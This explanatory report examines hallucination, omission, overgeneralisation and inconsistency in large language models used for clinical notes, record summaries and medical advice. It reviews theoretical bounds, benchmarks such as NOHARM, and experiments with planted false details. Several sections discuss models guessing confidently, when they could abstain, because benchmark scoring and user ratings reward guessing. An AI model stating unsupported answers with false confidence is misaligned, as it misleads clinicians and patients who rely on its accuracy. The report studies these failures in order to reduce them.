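# Hallucination, overgeneralisation and inconsistency of large language models in clinical use

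## The three failures and where they meet clinical work

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. The best-known families are GPT, Claude and Gemini, and medical software companies build products on them. In health care, they draft consultation notes, summarise patients' records, and answer questions from doctors about treatment and from patients about almost anything. They can fail by stating something that has no support (hallucination), by stretching a finding beyond the people studied (overgeneralisation), or by answering the same question differently at different times (inconsistency). Leaving out something important (omission) should be considered alongside these failures, because a note or summary can mislead without containing a false sentence.

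### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation on the lengthened text. A 300-word note takes roughly 400 rounds. In training, engineers adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a vast body of writing. Further training then favours replies that people or automatic graders rate well. Newer models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, also token by token. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for medical large language models*, point out that this procedure produces flexible writing but does not in itself guarantee that the result is true or logically valid.

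Suppose a model drafting a clinical note has reached the heading "Allergies". Both "none known" and "penicillin" are common continuations in medical notes. The model also works from the consultation transcript, which usually makes whatever the patient said much more probable. But the basic procedure has no separate step for looking up the answer. If nobody mentioned allergies, the model still has to produce a next token, and "penicillin" fits the pattern of a medical note about as well as "not discussed".

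Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. If a token has probability *p* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* its chance is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Take a model that gives three blood pressure drugs probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero the software simply takes the most probable token every time. Low temperature therefore makes answers steadier, which is not the same as making them right: if the most probable drug is the wrong one, a temperature of zero returns the wrong drug on every run. (Even at zero some variation can survive, since tiny rounding differences in the hardware can tip a near tie.)

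Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search before the model answers. The system fetches documents, such as guidelines, journal articles or pages of the patient's record, and adds passages from them to the text the model works from. The model then generates its answer in the usual way. It can draw on material newer than its training, and the product can show references that a reader can open. Retrieval also adds new sources of error. The search can miss the right document or fetch an outdated one, and the model can misstate a document that the search found correctly.

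### What the terms mean

In this report, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that its source text or the medical evidence does not support. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, instead count any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content, which also covers much overgeneralisation. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed the field up to July 2026 and found no agreed definition. They warn that the differences make it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are. Their evidence was thin, since only five of the 21 sources they included were empirical studies.

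One of the schemes that Heydari and Alavi list sorts statements by whether they conflict with the input, the model's own earlier output, or established fact. The distinction between input and fact matters most in the clinic because the two need different checks. If a note includes a drug that the patient never mentioned, it conflicts with the input, and anyone with the recording can check this. A wrong dose conflicts with medical knowledge, and spotting it takes training or a reference book. A note can also pass one check and fail the other. If a patient wrongly says that she takes 50 mg of a drug whose usual dose is 5 mg, a faithful note records 50 mg and flags it. A note that changes the figure to 5 mg without saying so matches the usual dose but misreports what the patient said.

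"Hallucination" is the common word in the medical literature, but it has critics. In medicine it means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model perceives nothing. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for the false memories with which some people with brain damage fill gaps, without meaning to deceive. *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) prefers "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to the truth. It makes the fair point that a model's true and false sentences come from the same process, and argues that a special word for the false ones therefore wrongly suggests a breakdown in a system that otherwise sees the world correctly, and may lead engineers to attempt the wrong repairs.

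Omission means leaving something clinically important out of a model's output. Overgeneralisation means drawing a conclusion broader than the evidence supports, such as one about all patients from a trial in one group. Inconsistency means giving different answers to the same clinical question when someone repeats it or rewords it without changing its medical meaning. Repeatability is narrower than consistency and means agreement between answers when the input and settings are identical. Temperature directly affects repeatability, but rewording can change the answer at any temperature because different words produce different probabilities. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a safety test built from real requests for specialist advice, checked for inconsistency by having physicians alter case details without changing the appropriate recommendation.

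### One invented case

A woman of 79 sees her general practitioner (GP) about a blood pressure of 168/94. She mentions that she gets dizzy when she stands up and that her ankles swell by evening. Nobody mentions allergies. Software drafts the note. Later, the GP asks a second tool to summarise a new trial of a fictional tablet, drug X, in adults aged 50 to 70 with high blood pressure. Over four years, 3% of those who took drug X had a stroke, compared with 4% of those who took a placebo. The GP then describes the patient to the tool and asks which established drug to start. A colleague asks the same tool the same question.

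| Failure | What the material held | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, against the source | No talk of allergies | The note lists a penicillin allergy |
| Omission | Dizziness on standing | The note leaves it out |
| Overgeneralisation | A trial in people aged 50 to 70 | "Drug X prevents strokes in people with high blood pressure" |
| Inconsistency | One question, asked twice | Amlodipine for the GP, indapamide for the colleague |
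| Hallucination, against medical knowledge | A usual amlodipine dose of 5 or 10 mg a day | "Amlodipine 50 mg once daily" |

The summary of the trial leaves out the age range, so the GP cannot tell from it that the trial included nobody like this patient. Nothing in the summary is invented. The error is both an omission and an overgeneralisation, because leaving out the age range makes the sentence broader than the trial's findings.

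The two drug recommendations are harder to judge because both drugs lower blood pressure, and doctors could reasonably disagree about which to choose for many patients. This patient's ankles matter because amlodipine often causes ankle swelling. A difference between two runs does not prove that either answer is wrong, and matching answers may share a mistake. But a GP who asks only once gets one confident answer and no hint that another was nearly as likely.

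### Four uses, and who can catch the error

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found in January and February 2026 that 72% of US physicians used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The question covered 17 uses, not all of which need a language model. Physicians may have begun using AI more often since then. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of US physicians said they used AI daily, though its publisher, Doximity, makes AI tools for doctors.

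**Scribes.** An AI scribe turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes how this works at the Cleveland Clinic. The patient consents, the software records the conversation, a language model turns it into a formatted draft in the electronic record, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. According to *Beyond human ears*, one large US health system reported that more than 7,000 physicians had used scribes in over 2.5 million encounters in 14 months. In Britain, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 GPs used one and another 23% had done so in the past. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using one in August 2025. The two surveys used different samples, so the difference between their results is only a rough guide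 to growth.

Of the four uses, this one has the best protection against error, because the clinician who signs the note was in the room. But that protection depends on the clinician's memory, often at the end of a long clinic. Once the note is signed, later readers will generally assume the patient reported the penicillin allergy.

**Record summaries.** In the American Medical Association's survey, 28% of physicians used AI to summarise patients' charts, compared with 12% in 2024. The reader of a summary has usually not read the full record, because the summary is meant to save her from doing so. She can check its statements against the record, but each check takes some of the time the tool was meant to save, and when the summary omits something, there is no statement for her to check.

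**Advice to clinicians** is the use that has grown fastest. The share of physicians using AI to summarise research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in early 2026, while 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical questions. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, most often treatment.

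Doctors have the training to question a bad answer, and often have a reference to check. But Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports, from the same study, that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. It makes sense for clinicians to ask about what they don't know, but it means that many questions come from people less able than a specialist to notice that a dose is odd or that a trial excluded patients like theirs.

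**Advice to patients.** Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose. These purposes included working out what was causing symptoms (25%), understanding laboratory results (20%) and deciding whether to see a doctor (15%). Kim and colleagues note that patients may lack the expertise to judge what they read. A clinician can step in only if the patient consults one, and many do not. In a poll from February and March 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice. Some of the rest presumably had nothing that needed a doctor. When Gallup, the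 polling company, asked more directly, 14% of recent users said that the AI's information or advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days.

### When an error matters

A rough way to judge how much an error matters is to multiply the severity of its consequences by the chance that it goes unnoticed and the chance that someone then acts on it. The resulting order can differ from how alarming the errors look. In the invented case, a pharmacist or the prescribing software would very probably stop the 50 mg dose, although it looks the most alarming. Drugs that lower blood pressure can make dizziness on standing worse, so a colleague who prescribes one from a note that omits the 79-year-old woman's dizziness could cause a fall and a broken hip, even though the omission looks harmless. The false allergy may do no harm for years, until a doctor treating pneumonia avoids the best antibiotic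 because of it.

Researchers have scales for the first of these factors, the harm that could follow if someone relied on the output. Kim and colleagues use one that runs from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). Wu and colleagues had specialists rate each action a doctor might take in a case, so that a model loses marks both for recommending a harmful action and for leaving out a needed one. These scales don't measure how often a reader would catch the error before relying on it.

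That chance also depends on how accurate the tool is. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and Wu and colleagues observe that high accuracy can make it worse. A GP who finds a mistake in every second draft will read every draft, but if only one draft in 200 contains a mistake, she may well sign it after so many clean ones. Wu and colleagues add that developers nevertheless expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models cannot reliably flag uncertain outputs.

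## Theory of why models hallucinate and whether they must

How long clinicians must keep checking these tools depends partly on whether engineers could ever eliminate the errors. Several groups have tried to prove mathematically whether hallucination can be eliminated, and their conclusions appear to contradict one another. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups define "hallucination" and "inevitable" differently.

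### Facts that appear only once

The best-known result, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), concerns arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule. What a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary in this sense, whereas anyone who has learned arithmetic can work out that 572 is less than 120,523. Medicine contains both facts that follow a rule, such as a dose converted from milligrams to micrograms, and arbitrary ones, such as the name of the third author of an old case report. Many clinical facts lie in between. For example, a doctor who knows what a class of drugs does can make a fair guess about a new drug in that class.

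However large the training data, some arbitrary facts will be missing from it. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is based on the facts that appear exactly once, because a sample with many of these has probably missed many others like them. If they make up 20% of a sample, roughly 20% of further facts drawn from the same source will be new.

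The argument also assumes that the model is calibrated, in a sense suited to generating text. If we group statements that a calibrated model produces with about the same probability, that probability matches how often those statements occur, on average, in the kind of text it learned from. A model that only repeated its training data would not be calibrated, because it would produce the facts in that data too often and never produce the missing 20%. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements outside its training data. Nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones from the false, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true (there are far more ways to invent a case report than there are case reports), so nearly all of that 20% is false.

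The simplest version of the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *n*, the number of training documents. *C* measures miscalibration, and *F*/*H* is the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. Suppose a model learns from a million documents, *M* is 20%, *C* is 5%, and there is one true statement for every million false ones. The bound is 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 14% of what the model generates would be false. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that this result is useful in practice because simple counts from the training data can predict hallucination rates, provided the model is well calibrated.

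The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, every training fact is true, the world does not change, and the model writes without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make the result more striking, since errors in real training data should only add to the problem. The proof also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is the assumption that matters most for medicine. Kalai and Vempala also prove a looser version, but strong patterns weaken the bound, and medicine has many patterns. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that a fact in this framework is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. Even a withdrawn treatment guideline would count as a fact if the source still contained it.

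Das and Srivastava show that, under similar assumptions, any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone cannot eliminate such a model's errors. A model could avoid hallucinating by only repeating its training data, but it could then do little more than retrieve existing text.

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and two of their exceptions are important in health care. The first is references to published papers. Most papers appear many times across the web, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Invented references must have another cause, such as the model's limited capacity, and looking references up in a database should help. The second is text given to the model. Software can compare a summary with its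 source and discard whatever the source does not support, so Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur. The theorem therefore does not show that an AI scribe with access to the transcript must sometimes invent details such as a penicillin allergy.

### From judging statements to writing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Three of its four authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation. The paper compares writing a statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

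Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or wrong, because it assigns a probability to every statement. In one such test, half the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are errors picked at random. A statement is accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors, and rejected otherwise.

A model can fail in two ways, and both affect what it writes. Each error that it accepts takes up more than 1/*E* of its output, so a model that accepts 10% of the errors devotes at least 10% of its output to them. Now suppose that it also rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training source. If it is calibrated, about 10% of its output falls below the threshold. There are too few valid statements to fill that space at such low probabilities, so most of it goes to errors as well. Adding the two gives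 the lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ

*V* is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. The factor of 2 appears because half of the test statements are valid and half are errors. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test statements would give a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

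When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model cannot reliably judge those it has seen only once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, one trained only to predict text, to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this rate, so the minimum could not be much higher. On 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

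Other errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, although the answer follows a simple rule. DeepSeek-R1, which generates working before it answers, counted letters reliably. Errors can also come from false statements in the training data or from questions unlike anything in it. These causes need different remedies, since better reasoning fixes the counting but cannot supply a birthday that the training data never contained.

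Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Ordinary training to predict text pushes a model towards calibration, because correcting a mismatch at the threshold would improve its predictions. Later training can make calibration worse, and OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Nearly all the products that doctors and patients use have had this later training, so the lower bound does not determine how often they must err.

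### The reward for guessing

Further training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers compete on these scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

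They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

Suppose that a model is 60% sure of a drug dose. Under ordinary grading a guess has an expected score of 0.6, so guessing beats abstaining. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the expected score becomes 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

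| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong dose | Expected score of a guess, 60% sure | Expected score of a guess, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

In clinical use, the penalty can be read as the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. A hospital that judged a wrong dose to be nine times as harmful as a right dose is beneficial would choose *t* = 0.9. But using one threshold for a whole test treats a wrong dose of insulin like a wrong dose of vitamin C. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they reject it as impractical because harm varies with the problem, the product and the user. That may be too pessimistic for medicine, where researchers already have scales of harm.

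The rule also depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time but acts as though it were right 90% of the time, it will keep guessing at *t* = 0.75 and lose points. More training under the rule might correct this, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports no experiment that tried it. The paper's case against ordinary grading is persuasive about incentives but leaves open how much of today's hallucination those incentives cause. OpenAI's plain-language account of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, nevertheless maintains that adding a few separate tests of uncertainty is not enough and that the main scoreboards have to change.

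*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many people preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. A company that trains its model on customers' ratings could therefore reward the same behaviour as the benchmarks do.

### The case that no model can escape

A broader argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot calculate. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) imagines a "ground truth" that assigns one correct output to every possible input, and counts any mismatch with it as a hallucination. The proof uses a method called diagonalisation. It lists all the models and all the possible questions, then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second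 question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. A program could compute the resulting ground truth, yet every model gets at least one question wrong. A refinement of the proof makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. Using one model to check another does not help, because the pair is also a model on the list.

The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers to be different from the ones the models give. It shows that for any list of models there is some possible world in which they all err, and it gives no reason to think that pharmacology belongs to that world. Xu and colleagues connect the proof to the real world by observing that their formal world is part of it, which is a much bigger step than they suggest. Infinitely many errors can also be vanishingly rare in use, since infinitely many questions are longer than anything a person will ever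 type. Even *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which offers its own impossibility theorem, acknowledges a result that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

The tasks Xu and colleagues identify as prone to hallucination are also unlike clinical work. One is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, which can become very slow as the list grows. Deciding whether a patient mentioned an allergy is computationally easy by comparison. Xu and colleagues concede that their theory does not explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power. Most of the mistakes a scribe or summariser makes are on such problems.

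Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add two arguments. The first concerns undecidable problems, which no program can solve correctly in every case, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. The second is that a model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and that the number of examples it needs grows with the number of facts it has to learn. The second argument is more relevant to medicine, which has many rare diseases and drug interactions. But the model does not have to store every fact, because it can look up some of them, such as drug doses in a formulary.

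Bélisle-Pipon (2024), in *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine*, reaches a similar conclusion without theorems. Bélisle-Pipon argues that better data or algorithms will not cure the errors, because the models fundamentally predict likely text and do not weigh evidence. Predicting likely text does not guarantee truth, but that does not mean errors must stay common. In the counting example, a newer model removed a whole class of mistakes while still predicting one token at a time. The flat claim that these models do not reason also looks weaker now than it did in December 2024. Bélisle-Pipon's practical advice, to connect models to trusted medical databases and have experts validate their output, does not depend on that claim.

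### Abstaining and what it costs

Kalai and colleagues reply to the impossibility arguments by describing a simple machine that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it says "I don't know" to anything it can't answer with them. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to models with access to outside knowledge. Others rule out refusal as a solution by definition. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task when a model is asked for a sentence it cannot generate. Mohsin and colleagues likewise treat a refusal as a sign that the model is incomplete.

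When this second camp calls failure inevitable, it mostly means that no system can answer every question correctly. Kalai and colleagues ask whether a system has to state falsehoods. The two answers are compatible, because a system that can't answer a question correctly can still say that it doesn't know. The question about falsehoods is more useful in a clinic, because a false dose, unlike a blank, does not prompt anyone to look up the correct one.

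However, a model that abstains to avoid false answers may also leave answerable questions unanswered, and Imamura shows that this is unavoidable in formal arithmetic. A standard formal theory of arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest open. Results that logicians had by the 1950s imply that no program that always finishes can say yes to everything the theory proves, say no to everything it refutes and abstain on the rest. To avoid every false answer, a program that always finishes must also abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. This obstacle disappears in domains where some procedure can settle every question, such as a formulary with a finite number of entries. Imamura adds that the theorem concerns worst cases and does not estimate how often real models hallucinate. For a clinic, the practical drawback depends on how often the tool abstains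 when it could have helped, and clinicians would stop using a tool that declined nine questions in ten, even if it was very safe.

### Why models answer anyway

A model can abstain at the right times only if something inside it distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it cannot. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for this distinction in ten fairly small open models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They used three sets of questions, some with answers and some without. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an admission such as "I don't know". This comparison matched what the model then did in about 98% of cases.

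When one answerable question was compared with one unanswerable question, the models leaned more towards answering the answerable one 81% of the time on average. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component of the models an adjustable strength and trained these strengths to widen the gap between the two kinds of question. A small group of components, typically about 5% of the total, controlled the decision to answer or abstain. Components that push the model towards answering act in the earlier layers, while those that push it towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse a leaning that has already built up. Even strengthening the abstaining components to 1,000 times their normal level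 left most of the wrong decisions to answer unchanged. A small separate program that read the same components made better decisions about when to abstain.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control more than of knowledge. That seems right for the questions they used. In one set, the reading passages do not contain the answer, which closely resembles a transcript in which nobody mentions allergies. But none of the questions was clinical, and the main analysis covered models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with some findings repeated at 27 to 35 billion. The experiments also did not test what causes the early push towards answering. Grading that rewards guesses is a plausible cause, but nobody has yet shown a direct link.

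### Clinical errors outside the theorems

Most of these theorems treat a model as working alone, but clinical products usually add retrieved documents and a human reader. Retrieval supplies many of the facts that training missed. Kalai and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful, and Mohsin and colleagues add that irrelevant passages interfere when a model is given too much retrieved text. Human checking reduces errors more directly, though theorems about the model can't predict how many a clinician will catch. If 2% of an AI scribe's statements are false and the clinician corrects nine in ten of them, 0.2% of the statements in the signed note are false.

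The theory is a poor fit for omissions in clinical notes. Kalai and colleagues list leaving out details among the reasonable ways to handle uncertainty. That is good advice for a biography, but a clinical note that leaves out a patient's dizziness may be more dangerous than one that records it as uncertain.

A model gets a birthday wrong because there is no pattern to follow, whereas it overgeneralises by extending a pattern too far. For example, it may write "Drug X prevents strokes in people with high blood pressure" when the trial's findings were narrower. Proofs that classify every statement as true or false and rely on facts without patterns are of little use for estimating how often models overgeneralise.

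These results also explain little about inconsistency. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output per question, whereas two blood pressure drugs may both be reasonable choices. The statistical bounds apply to the overall rate of false statements, but models with the same rate can behave very differently. Suppose one model always gives the same wrong dose for 10% of drugs, while another gives a wrong dose for each drug on 10% of runs. Both have an error rate of 10%. A doctor could soon expose the second model's errors by repeating the question, but the first model would give the same wrong dose each time.

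## Benchmark tests of medical answers

These theorems do not show how often a particular model answers medical questions incorrectly. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. Because every model is tested on the same cases, researchers can rank the models, repeat the test when a new one comes out, and change one detail of a case to see whether the answer changes. But the results can depend as much on the scoring method as on the model. In two benchmarks from 2026, one team reported failure rates as low as 2.9% and another reported an average of 89.8%. Most of that difference comes from what each team counted as a failure.

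### How NOHARM scores an answer

The cases in NOHARM come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies using only the patient's records. Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 Stanford Health Care consultations from 2023 and 2024. Three physicians chose 149 candidates and altered incidental details, such as exact ages and laboratory values, to keep the patients anonymous. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and every specialist reviewer had to approve both the case and its recommendations. The cases keep much of the clutter of real queries, although reviewers adjusted the recommendations or filled in missing details in 61% of them.

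The marking scheme lists what a doctor might plausibly do in each case. To compile it, the team asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions. Physicians then merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct options, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug at a stated dose. Three physicians independently rated every option. An action that none of the eight models suggested could be missing from the list, and a model being tested would then lose no marks for leaving it out.

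The ratings, which run from 1 to 9, combine an established method for judging whether an action's benefits outweigh its harms with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. A model can err by omission or by commission, where commission means recommending something the patient should not receive.

| Rating | The physicians' view of the action | Possible error | Severity | Weight in the score |
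|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Omission | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Appropriate | Omission | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Appropriate | Omission | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Commission | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Commission | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Commission | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. If they disagreed, it drops to moderate.

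The models write their advice as free text. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, picks out the recommended actions and matches them to the list, and Gemini 3.5 Flash corrects the judge's mistakes. To check the judge, Wu and colleagues compared it with three physicians on 1,410 decisions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.80 between the judge and the physicians and 0.78 among the physicians.

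The main measure is the share of cases in which a model's advice contained at least one potentially severe error. An overall score combines precision (the weighted share of a model's recommendations that were appropriate) with recall (the weighted share of the needed actions that it covered). Suppose a patient needs three actions, rated 9, 8 and 7. A model that recommends the last two and nothing harmful covers two-thirds of the list, but its recall is only 9/33, or 27%, because the action it missed carries 24 of the 33 points. Its precision is 100%, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 43%.

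### What NOHARM found

Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and four clinical retrieval tools, and based their main results on 20 recent models and all four tools. Depending on the system, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Recommending nothing could have done so in 37% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and nearly every model had lower recall than precision.

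Doing nothing can cause only omissions, so the 37% figure means that 37% of the cases must contain an action that all three physicians thought it severely harmful to leave out. In the other 63%, a severe omission was impossible. If four-fifths of the worst model's severe cases involved omissions, it left out a critical action in about 20 of every 37 cases that required one, a much higher rate than 24.6%.

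Errors of commission were rarer, but some were alarming. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, described another dose as reasonable if she took preventive drugs first and received the infusion more slowly.

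Each case also has ten variants, which makes 1,000 in all. A language model generated 20 possible changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, and specialists picked ten that should not affect the advice. Every system scored worse on these variants, though the retrieval tools' scores fell less than the general models'. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the published comparison tracks each system's worst score as the number of variants grows, and a worst score can only fall or stay level as attempts are added. Repeating the unaltered case would probably produce some of the same decline.

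The 1,100 tasks include 11 versions of each case, and a model that does badly on one version tends to do badly on the others. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between versions at 0.5 to 0.85, which means the tasks provide about as much information as 120 to 180 unrelated ones. The paper's confidence intervals account for this correlation.

### Medical tools and medical models

The four clinical retrieval tools had the lowest severe-error rates in NOHARM, with no statistically significant differences among them. As a group, they also beat the four best general models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and one with openly available weights. These tests used the companies' application programming interfaces (APIs). When people typed a subset of the cases into clinical products by hand, scores were lower wherever results from both methods existed, although the test dates also differed.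 Doctors who use these products on a website may therefore get somewhat worse advice than the main results suggest.

Vishwanath and colleagues reported the opposite ranking in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, where general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. Either kind of system would need to prove safer on more than one set of tasks before it could be called safer in general.

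Medical models hallucinated more than general-purpose models in tests by Kim and colleagues. The current version of their paper, *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), covers 11 models and seven tasks that involve medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. It counts only errors that could alter a clinical decision as hallucinations. The seven general-purpose models had a median of 76.6% of answers free of hallucination, compared with 51.3% for the four medical models. The reported test statistic implies that if each general-purpose model is paired with each medical model, the general-purpose one did better in 27 of the 28 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6% without special prompting, while medical models such as Google's MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

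Physicians then examined the remaining hallucinations and attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge. For example, a model may correctly state that amlodipine can cause ankle swelling but still attribute to the drug swelling that began a month before the patient started taking it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes more from broad training and strong reasoning than from narrow medical training. The audit supports the claim about reasoning. The comparison between general and medical models is weaker evidence, because medical models are often smaller than the leading general ones, and 11 models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of specialisation. The result does not contradict NOHARM, because the language model inside a clinical retrieval tool may well be a general one.

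### False details planted in the question

The cases in NOHARM contain distractions but no deliberate falsehoods. Real questions sometimes contain false details, since a referral letter can repeat an old mistake and a patient can misremember the name of a test. In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published an experiment in *Communications Medicine* that tested how models respond to such errors. They wrote 300 physician-checked vignettes, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Every vignette had a short and a long version with the same medical content.

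An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail, for instance by explaining what a high result on a non-existent test meant. At default settings, the six models did this in 66% of answers on average, and the best, GPT-4o, did it in 53%. The scoring is lenient in one respect, because a model could pass by ignoring the false detail without alerting the doctor to it. All six models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

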